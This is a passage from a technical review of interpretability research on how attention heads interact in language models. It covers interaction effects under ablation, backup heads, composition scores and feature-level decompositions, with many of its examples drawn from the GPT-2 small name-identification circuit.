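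L8H6 has the largest effect in the clean run and almost none in the corrupted one. Its output directs the name movers to the position of "Mary", but in the corrupted prompt that position holds another name. The heads that detect a repeated name follow the same pattern. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by their effect in the clean run, but only L5H5 does by its effect in the corrupted run. However, the name mover L9H6 ranks 142nd out of 144 in the clean run, because removing it alone improves the model's answer.

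These differences are a problem for the independent-heads view. For L9H9, the two effects differ by a factor of nearly nine.

### When interactions vanish

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what makes an interaction large or small. Let $s$ move the head's output gradually from its corrupted value, at 0, to its clean value, at 1. Let $t$ do the same for everything that bypasses the head, and let $g(s,t)$ be the resulting logit difference. The effect in the clean run is $g(1,1) - g(0,1)$, and the effect in the corrupted run is $g(1,0) - g(0,0)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

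$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in the rest of the residual stream. The matrix $\bar{H}$ holds the second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the values between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the head's output is the same for both prompts, if the rest of the residual stream is the same, or if later layers only add the two changes together.

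Attention is a source of interactions between heads because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. Suppose one head sets a query to 1, another sets the matching key to 1, and the query and key are otherwise 0. The score is 1 if both heads are present and 0 if either is missing, so neither head affects the score without the other.

The formula also implies that similar prompts produce small interactions. In GPT-2 small, changing one word from singular to plural gave almost the same ranking of heads in both directions, with a correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

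A model can also lack interactions because of how it was built. Researchers often test interpretability methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which keeps most effects additive. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, every interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured was effectively zero. A method that scores heads one at a time could therefore do well on these models and still fail on trained ones.

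### From one head to several

For a set of heads, the loss from removing all of them is the sum of the single losses plus an interaction for every subset of two or more:

$$L(C) = \sum_{h \in C} L(h) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C\\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, L(R)$$

For two heads this is the formula from the Dolores example. For three heads the last term is

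$$I(A,B,C) = L(A,B,C) - L(A,B) - L(A,C) - L(B,C) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)$$

If any one of the three can do the whole job, as in the earlier example, the entire loss is in this three-way term.

The sign of an interaction depends on whether the experimenter removes heads from an intact model or adds them to an ablated one. When removing heads, the pair interaction is one head's effect without the other minus its effect with the other. When adding heads, the subtraction runs the other way. In the three models from the Dolores example, where the intact pair is worth 6, the results are:

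| Relation between A and B | Gain from adding A alone | Gain from adding B alone | Gain from adding both | Interaction when adding | Interaction when removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| Mutual backups | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | +6 |

INT, the interaction for a single head, uses the same subtraction as the interaction for adding heads, so it is positive for L8H6, which works with other heads, and negative for L9H9, because other components compensate when it is removed. The pair and group results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues below use the sign convention for removing heads.

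### Pairs and groups in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. All 36 pairs had a negative interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the heads work in series. The strongest was between L8H6 and L5H5. Removing L5H5 normally causes a drop of 1.082, but only 0.579 if L8H6 has already been removed.

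L5H5 keeps about half its effect in that case because three other S-inhibition heads still work. If everything it does passes through the four S-inhibition heads, its four pair interactions should add up to roughly its whole effect. They do, and so do those of most of the other heads:

| Head | Loss when removed alone | Sum of its interactions with the four S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5, induction | 1.082 | −1.013 |
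| L3H0, duplicate-token | 0.544 | −0.446 |
| L4H11, previous-token | 0.451 | −0.495 |
| L6H9, induction | 0.443 | −0.520 |
| L5H9, induction | 0.380 | −0.402 |
| The other four heads together | 0.518 | −0.611 |

Over all nine heads, the losses add up to 3.42 and the interactions to −3.49. The match in size is only approximate because the sums leave out interactions among three or more heads, but it is what we would expect if these heads affect the answer almost entirely through the S-inhibition heads, as Wang and colleagues concluded from path patching. A negative interaction alone could also come from an AND circuit, but the path-patching results make that unlikely here.

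All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. As in the earlier example of suppression, this is because the negative name mover does less harm when the S-inhibition head is missing, not because the heads are backups for each other. For example, L10H7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 without L8H6.

In a larger comparison, the effects of removing heads were far from additive. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. If these effects added up, removing all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the actual drop is 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from removing the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it by 1.08 toward the wrong name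 when the circuit is missing.

Measuring components in pairs can also correct an account obtained by tracing paths. On another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs as mainly a chain, each relying on those before it. In four of the six pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the negative interactions that a chain would produce. But removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. MLP 2 partly makes up for the loss of MLP 1, so single removals understate how much the two matter together.

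### Which backup heads respond

If a head is a backup for the name movers, removing it should cost more once they are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labeled backups:

| Head | Loss when removed from the intact model | Loss when the name movers are already missing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
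| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

L10H2 behaves like a backup, and L11H2 changes from hurting the answer to helping it. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 barely change when the name movers are removed, although they are among the four heads that most resemble name movers. This is consistent with the original experiment, which selected heads by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, so it can include heads that do the same thing with or without the name movers.

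The negative name mover L10H7 has the largest response when the name movers are missing, though it isn't one of the eight supposed backups. It goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of about 1.5, while the eight backups together change by 1.06. Gupta and colleagues also found that part of the apparent repair in GPT-2 XL is a loss of suppression.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of before-and-after comparison into a search method. The researcher supplies a set of primary heads, such as the name movers. The method measures how much the model's output changes when each of the other heads is removed, first with the primary heads present and then without them. It ranks the other heads by how much larger the change is without the primary heads.

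They also prove that scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can't always find backups. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary head is present and 0 if it is missing, and let $b$ be the same for the backup. Suppose the output is

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

In the intact model, $q$ is 1, so the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, so it looks like a head that does nothing. When the primary head is removed, the output equals $b$. Measuring heads one at a time cannot reveal the mechanism, even in this simple case.

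The change in a head's effect also equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including those among three or more heads, so the method measures their total without testing every subset. For the three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 283 ablation runs, compared with 567 to measure every pair between the two groups.

In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual losses. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals and 50% for chance. Using only interactions between pairs of heads gave 93%, so interactions among larger groups seem to add little here.

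The method's top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, but that may be partly a problem with the labels. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight instead lowered it by 0.90. This test isn't decisive either, because heads chosen only for tending to be active at the same time as the name movers produced a loss of 1.97, even though removing those heads matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely.

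Gong and colleagues also looked for backups to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using repeated random tokens. In all eight models, adding the heads they selected completed the circuit better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. In a separate test of how well the ranking predicts which heads carry the repair, the average rank correlation was 0.12. The method can probably find useful groups of heads, but it predicts the role of each head poorly.

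### Every subset of ten heads

An interaction between two heads may depend on which other heads are present. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the Mary and John circuit. They replaced each missing head's output with its average over other prompts and left the model's other 134 heads in place.

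They then divide each head's value into three parts. If $V(C)$ is the logit difference when the model keeps the set $C$ of the ten heads, the gain from adding head $i$ is

$$G(i \mid C) = V(C \cup \{i\}) - V(C)$$

The unique part $U_i$ is the smallest gain in any context. The redundant part $R_i$ is the gain when none of the other nine heads is present minus the smallest gain. The synergistic part $S_i$ is the largest gain minus the gain when none of the others is present:

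$$U_i = \min_C G(i \mid C), \qquad R_i = G(i \mid \emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G(i \mid C) - G(i \mid \emptyset)$$

For L8H6, an S-inhibition head, the gain is 0.467 with none of the other nine heads, 0.320 in the worst context and 1.815 in the best, nearly six times the worst. The unique part is therefore 0.320, the redundant part 0.147 and the synergistic part 1.348.

For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues calculate the interaction from adding both heads:

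$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = V(C \cup \{i,j\}) - V(C \cup \{i\}) - V(C \cup \{j\}) + V(C)$$

A pair's synergy is its largest positive value in any of the 256 possible contexts, and its redundancy is the size of its most negative value. A pair can have both, which a single signed number per pair could hide. Such a number could also miss combinations of three heads. For instance, if the right answer depends on whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, knowing only two of the bits doesn't help.

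Because the measure uses the extremes, a large effect in a single unusual context counts as much as the same effect in all 256. The measure therefore shows what two heads can do in some version of the model, but not what they usually do in the intact model.

### Do the two papers agree?

The two methods can be compared on 12 pairs: the four S-inhibition heads with L5H5, L3H0 and L4H11. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads from the intact model, while Aghilar and colleagues added them to partly ablated ones, so a serial dependency should be negative in the first case and count as synergy in the second. The averages over the four S-inhibition heads are:

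| Paired with the S-inhibition heads | Interaction when removing | Synergy when adding | Redundancy when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5, induction | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| L3H0, duplicate-token | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.000 |
| L4H11, previous-token | −0.12 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

The papers agree on all three groups. Near-zero redundancy also means that these pairs hardly ever act as backups, whichever other heads are present. This is stronger evidence for a serial dependency than a measurement in the intact model alone.

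Two experiments measured the effect of adding L9H9, but they added it in different ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted an output that L9H9 had already computed in the clean run, when the S-inhibition heads were directing its attention to "Mary", and found that it added 2.575 to the corrupted run. Aghilar and colleagues added L9H9 without the other nine heads, so it computed its output in a model without those S-inhibition heads, and the logit difference changed by −0.052. The prompts and ablation methods also differed, but the results most likely differ because L9H9 can't find the right name by itself.

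Aghilar and colleagues claim that three heads, including L4H11, are nearly invisible to single-head patching, but for L4H11 this also depends on the test. L4H11 has almost no effect when it is the only one of the ten heads present, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed it from the intact model, it had the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads.

Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their averages for the ten heads don't support this. Synergy exceeds redundancy both for pairs of name movers (0.27 versus 0.17) and for pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.20 versus 0.04). When the researchers extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy, at 0.24 versus 0.20 for name movers and 0.16 versus 0.15 for S-inhibition heads. The classification of a pair evidently depends on which other heads the analysis includes. The extension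 also leaves out L10H2, the clearest backup among the heads that resemble or assist the name movers, so it can't confirm that result.

In the 26-head analysis, S-inhibition heads and negative name movers appear strongly redundant, which agrees with the positive interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. The word "redundant" is misleading, though, because neither kind of head can do the other's job.

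*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which compares removing attention heads and MLP neurons separately and together in medical language models, has a similar problem with labels. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the joint effect was 1.81 (24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. A joint effect below the sum fits a serial dependency better than components that back each other up, although it could also mean that one removal had already done most of the possible damage. The paper reports only one such measurement and no replication.

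### Replacing one head with another

Redundancy can also mean that one head could do another's job if someone adjusted it, even if the model doesn't make that adjustment itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure this for heads in the same layer. They remove head $i$, multiply the output of head $j$ by a number $\alpha$, and choose the $\alpha$ that brings the model's output closest to normal. The substitutability of $i$ by $j$ on input $x$ is

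$$S_{i \to j}(x) = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i \to j}(x;\alpha)}{D_i^{\text{drop}}(x)}$$

where $D_i^{\text{drop}}$ is how far the output moves when head $i$ is missing, and $D_{i\to j}$ is how far it remains from normal after the adjustment. If removing a head changes the output by 0.10 and rescaling another reduces this to 0.04, the score is 0.6. The score has a direction, because $j$ may be able to replace $i$ when $i$ can't replace $j$.

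In a vision model, the best substitute for a head varied greatly between images. Of five candidates tested on 32 images, the one that was most often best was best on only 31% of them. That share would be about 29% if the best substitute were random on each image. Heads with similar weights, outputs or attention patterns were no better as substitutes than dissimilar ones. A fixed list of backups may therefore be the wrong way to describe redundancy, at least in this model.

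The scores should be treated with some caution because the experimenter tunes $\alpha$ separately for each input. In the same vision model, the best substitute made up for 37% of the damage on average, but heads chosen at random or by other rules made up for 20% to 26% with the same tuning.

Among language models, larger ones had more substitutable heads. In Qwen2.5, the best substitute in the layer repaired 27% of the damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 44% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models have more heads to choose from, but the share repaired still rose from 16% to 27% when Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates.

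This can be true even though Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repair the loss of retrieval heads less, because the experiments measure different things. Heads in the same layer don't read each other's output, so head $j$ can't respond on its own when head $i$ is missing, and the experimenter makes the adjustment instead. A large model could have many heads that are able to replace each other but few that do.

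If head C can replace either A or B, removing one of them may do little damage, but C may not be able to replace both. Chen and colleagues tested every way of keeping three, six or nine of the 12 heads in the last layer of a vision model. When they kept three, the best set changed the model's output by 0.081 (in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), compared with 0.212 for the heads with the highest individual importance scores. If the heads worked independently, ranking them individually should have found the best set. However, the importance scores were approximate, and none of the experiments tested retrieval.

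### The cost of testing combinations

The number of possible interactions roughly doubles with each added head. Ten heads have 1,013 subsets of two or more, the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit have about 67 million, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Aghilar and colleagues took 21 minutes on one processor to test every subset of ten heads on five sets of prompts, but no one could test every subset of the whole model's heads.

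Measuring only pairs takes much less computation, with 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small and about 524,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. The method of Gong and colleagues takes even less, because the computation grows with the number of heads rather than the number of pairs. Scoring every head in Llama-3.1-8B on 48 short prompts took six minutes on one graphics processor. But the method gives only a total for each head, so a serial dependency on one primary head and redundancy with another may cancel out. The researcher must also know the primary heads in advance.

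### Choosing the comparison prompt

The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues created it by only swapping the two names, the interactions and the effects of the induction heads nearly disappeared. All four induction heads fell outside the top 26 when heads were ranked by the effect of removing them from the clean run. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead. A small interaction may therefore mean that the heads work independently, or just that the two prompts are too similar to show how the heads cooperate.

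The same problem would arise in a needle test whose two texts differed only in the name of the park. Heads that mark the needle's position would show almost no effect or interaction, even if the heads that copy "Dolores" depended on them. An experimenter could avoid this by also changing the question or moving the needle.

The interactions also vary between prompts of the same kind. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts in the corrupted run was larger than its average. The averages are precise because they come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, but they may describe few individual prompts well.

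### No pairwise measurements for long-context retrieval heads

Nearly all the detailed evidence on pairs of heads comes from one small model and sentences with two names. Needle tests identify retrieval heads in long texts, but no published study appears to have measured how individual pairs of those heads interact. Experiments on those heads remove or restore single heads, or disable ranked groups.

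Disabling many heads at once can hide opposing effects. Gema and colleagues found that in three of six models, disabling the 50 heads that scored highest on Wu and colleagues' measure slightly raised accuracy on BABILong, the test about objects in long stories. Those heads might be irrelevant to the task, or some might help while others hurt. Distinguishing these explanations requires removing heads one at a time and in pairs.

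Fifty retrieval heads form 1,225 pairs, so removing each head and each pair once would take 1,275 ablations, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gong and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The number of runs is therefore not the main obstacle. Each run would take far more compute with a 50,000-token text than with a short sentence, but an experimenter could start with 1,000-token haystacks, the shortest that Wu and colleagues used.

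## Reading connections from weights and internal features

Ablation and patching change the model's computation to reveal what heads pass to each other, but researchers can also look for this communication without changing anything. A head can directly affect a later head only if it writes along directions of the residual stream that the later head reads, and the weight matrices determine those directions. Some methods therefore use the weights alone. Others also use the model's activity on a particular prompt, which helps show whether the model uses a connection.

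### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for how well two heads match. If $W$ is the matrix with which the earlier head writes and $R$ is the matrix with which the later head reads, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix. $R$ is the later head's query-key matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, and the later head's output-value matrix for value composition. The score is 0 if the later head can't read anything that the earlier one writes. It is 1 only if both matrices use a single direction of the stream and the two directions coincide.

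For the cases in between, it helps to split each matrix by singular value decomposition (SVD) into components that each read one direction and write one direction. Wang shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength in its $k$-th direction, $q_\ell$ is the writer's share in its $\ell$-th direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. If the two heads were randomly oriented, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream (1/768 in GPT-2 small).

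The formula also implies that the score can miss a connection. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions equally, share exactly one, and have all their other directions at right angles. Then $C^2$ is 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096, less than a fifth of the chance level, even though the heads have a perfect one-dimensional channel. Scoring only the component of the earlier head that writes along the shared direction raises $C^2$ to 1/64, 12 times the chance level.

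### One-dimensional signals

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran into this problem in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads that communicate in the Mary and John circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then scored each of a head's 64 components separately. For writing to the name mover L9H9, one component of L8H6, an S-inhibition head, scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. The other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Two components of L3H0, a duplicate-token head, stood out for writing to the values of the S-inhibition heads. These signals seem to take up one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions.

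No component stood out between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, even though this is the standard example of key composition. A likely reason is that this connection has to carry the identity of the preceding token, which takes many dimensions, while a signal to avoid the first or second name needs only one and so shows up in the component scores. A broad connection shows up in the score for whole heads instead, which would also explain why Wang, who scored whole heads, ranked L4H11 first among the heads that write to the keys of every induction head.

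Merullo and colleagues checked the narrow connections by editing the weights. They deleted one component of one S-inhibition head at a time and measured L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the component with the highest composition score usually lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, although L7H3's component had little effect. When they instead kept only one component in each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 if they kept the one with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 if they kept the one with the largest singular value. L9H9 therefore appears not to use what the S-inhibition heads write most strongly.

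In another test, they replaced a head's entire output with a vector along the direction of one component. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover L9H9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was right. A single number, the vector's scale, can therefore direct the name mover's attention. Patching the signals between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases, so some preference for the right name must have remained on many prompts.

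The same signals matter in longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, then the same list shuffled with one item missing, and the model had to name the missing item. They varied the strongest components of three S-inhibition heads together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made L9H9 attend to different items. The regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten items. Setting the components to a region that suited the correct answer raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 86% with three items, and to about 51% with eight, roughly its normal accuracy with four.

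The experimenters had to know where the answer was to choose the region. The gain shows that L9H9 follows the signal and the model often fails because the signal is wrong. A supporter of the independent-heads view would have to explain why a copying head improves so much when nobody changes the head itself.

### A map of every possible connection

Wang computed composition scores for all pairs of heads in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The map also includes the MLP neurons and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70% to 89% of the head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from the chance level. In GPT-2 small, the shares were:

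| Kind of composition | Pairs well above chance | Pairs well below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of pairs were this far from chance in either direction. In two Pythia models with public training records, the strong connections appeared within the first thousand steps, and the below-chance pairs appeared later. Training therefore seems to separate some heads as well as connect others. Pairs far below chance are the closest match to the independent-heads view, though an MLP between two such heads could still carry a signal from one to the other.

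About half of all pairs score above chance, so such a score is weak evidence of communication. For a stricter test, Wang compared each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads passed, or about 4%. An algorithm that groups densely connected heads then found five communities. One, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers.

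To test whether this community matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower its loss was on the copy. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of this gain, while replacing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads contribute redundantly to induction, though each has almost no effect by itself.

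The comparison with random sets is less informative than it looks, because most of the damage comes from the five induction heads, which could have been found from their attention patterns. A better control would be those five plus 25 random heads. The figures also don't show that the heads are redundant. The other 25 heads add 33.9 percentage points, or about 1.4 points each, so replacing any one of them could have little effect even if their effects simply add up. Replacing only those 25 would help settle this. The loss should be about 34% if the effects of the two groups are additive, more if the induction heads depend on the other 25, and less if the 25 are backups.

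In a more drastic experiment based on the map, Wang pooled the scores of all heads to find the ten directions of the stream that they share most, and chose the two that carry the most information about position compared with token identity. Deleting these two directions at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But deleting the chosen directions also damaged the models in general. In GPT-2 small, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about five. In Pythia-2.8B it rose by 9.7 nats, a factor of about 16,000. A model this damaged can hardly predict anything, so its failure at induction is weak evidence of a specific effect on induction.

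### Possible connections and used connections

Wang describes the map as showing which connections are possible, not which are used. Matching weights are necessary but not sufficient for a head to change where a later head attends on a given prompt. The earlier head must also write along the shared direction at a position that the later head reads. For key composition, the later head's query must contain the component that matches this signal. The signal must also raise one position's attention score more than the others, because the softmax cancels any change that is equal across positions.

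A strong connection in the weights may have little effect on a given task. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights of GPT-2 small for unknown connections to head L9H9 and found an unusually strong one from a component of head L8H3. Yet deleting that component changed L9H9's preference between Mary and John by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to do something else. It attends from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but much less from "drinking". When the researchers added L8H3's signal to ordinary text, L9H9 attended slightly more on average to the words L8H3 had picked out, but not consistently. The connection could belong to a different task, or the model may hardly use it.

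Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, look for used connections by decomposing the attention score on each prompt. If the query-key matrix has singular directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, the score before the softmax and any scaling is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

A term is large only if the vector at the current position contains $u_k$ and the vector at the attended position contains $v_k$. The researchers discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and treat the rest as the signal. Usually no more than 20 terms remain, and often only two or three. L4H11 mainly uses one term, which seems to be enough to find the preceding token, while L3H0 uses many because it has to check whether two tokens are identical.

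To trace a circuit, they measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, keep the main contributors, and repeat the procedure for those heads. Each prompt needs only one run of the model. On 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the most frequent connections linked 21 heads. Because the trace started from the name movers, it could reach only 16 heads in the published circuit. It found 11 of those, along with active heads that the original researchers hadn't discussed, such as L2H8, which attends to the verb and feeds both L4H11 and L8H6.

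The rule for discarding terms makes attention look sparser than it is. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4. All except the 5 sum to zero, so the rule keeps only the 5 out of nine terms, although removing the 4 would reduce the score almost as much as removing the 5. Franco and Crovella also observe that negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Subtracting the signal one head sends to another usually lowered the logit difference, and adding more of the signal usually raised it, even though these changes barely altered the direction of the stream vector. The effects of removing several connections often added up when the connections ran in parallel, but often not when they ran in series. Weakening the signals into the name mover L9H6 lowered its attention but improved the answer, which fits the previous section's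 finding that the model does better without this head.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made the method more selective. They treated the output of one component along one direction as a candidate signal. They then removed candidates from the calculation, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention weight fell below a threshold. This procedure accounts for the softmax. On the same name task in Gemma-2 2B, circuits averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 under the earlier version.

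The results for L9H9 show that one head can do the same job using different input signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and L8H6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the correct name comes first in the pair, the second-item mark would point to the wrong person, and L9H9 instead receives vaguer signals about words that repeat or mirror an earlier one. The weights are the same in both cases, so a map of the weights can't show the difference.

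The descriptions of these signals need caution because a language model wrote them. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if another model accepted its description more often for texts with a strong signal than for random texts. This is a lenient test, but only 63% of signals passed it in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so it can't show which heads caused an MLP to write a signal.

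### Pairs of features

Singular directions come from one head's weights, and nothing guarantees that each has a simple meaning. Kamath and colleagues instead describe the stream in terms of features, directions that a separate network has learned so that a few at a time add up to almost any stream vector. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a first name. If $a_f(i)$ is how active feature $f$ is at position $i$ and $d_f$ is its direction, the attention score becomes

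$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$$

Each term in the sum pairs a query feature with a key feature, so it shows what the head is matching. The full expression also has terms for a constant and for the part of the residual stream that the features do not reproduce.

In the example about Aunt Sally, where Claude 3.5 Haiku has to give the name after a second "Aunt", this decomposition separates two groups of heads:

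1. At the first "Sally", one group attends back to "Aunt". The query contains a feature for first names, and the key contains a feature for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads write at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". They prepare the key.
2. At the second "Aunt", another group attends to "Sally". Its heads partly look for any name, and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle. They read the key and copy "Sally".

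This is the two-head arrangement from the theory of induction, but each step uses more than one head, and the heads match on meaning, not only on the exact word. The earlier intervention on the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys confirms that the second group of heads reads that feature. The evidence for the first group's role comes from attribution, since the researchers didn't remove those heads to see whether the feature disappeared.

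A single head can also combine more than one match. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the word after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features on the query and key sides match each other. Pairing a "Mary" feature with an aunt-or-uncle feature adds little to the score. The score is the sum of two matches that could each find "Sue", so blocking either one might have little effect on retrieval, even if only one head is involved.

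Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains attention scores but not how positions compete in the softmax. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", one may also need to explain why it attended less to another name. The examples also leave out position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

### One head with three behaviours

Features and singular directions both describe parts of a head. The whole head may be the wrong unit for this debate, because one head can do several unrelated things.

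Luger and colleagues found a clear case of one head with several behaviours in Claude Haiku 3.5, using HeadVis, a tool for examining a head's attention across a wide range of text. Earlier work had described the head as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and from the end of a split word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour. This description is still incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the attention patterns.

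Removing such a head would disrupt the model's handling of line breaks, years and long words all at once. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the three tasks share a mechanism, when they share only a head. Likewise, if removing a retrieval head also impairs other tasks, those tasks may use the same head as retrieval without sharing its mechanism.

Another head's attention made sense only after Luger and colleagues looked at what an earlier head had written. This head tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as in one country, though one city was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated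 word, "a".

The key at "a" contained a feature for things Zambian. An earlier head had written the feature there after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The later head was therefore comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia through a key that depended on the earlier head's output, which is key composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 8%.

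That test supports the comparison, but it doesn't show that the earlier head is necessary, because it changed only the query and not the key. A mismatch of countries also can't explain all of the original 87% attention, since the median was only 27% with the names of 51 other African countries. Still, someone who scored the later head by the words it attends to would have dismissed this case as noise, and Wu and colleagues' retrieval score has the same limitation.

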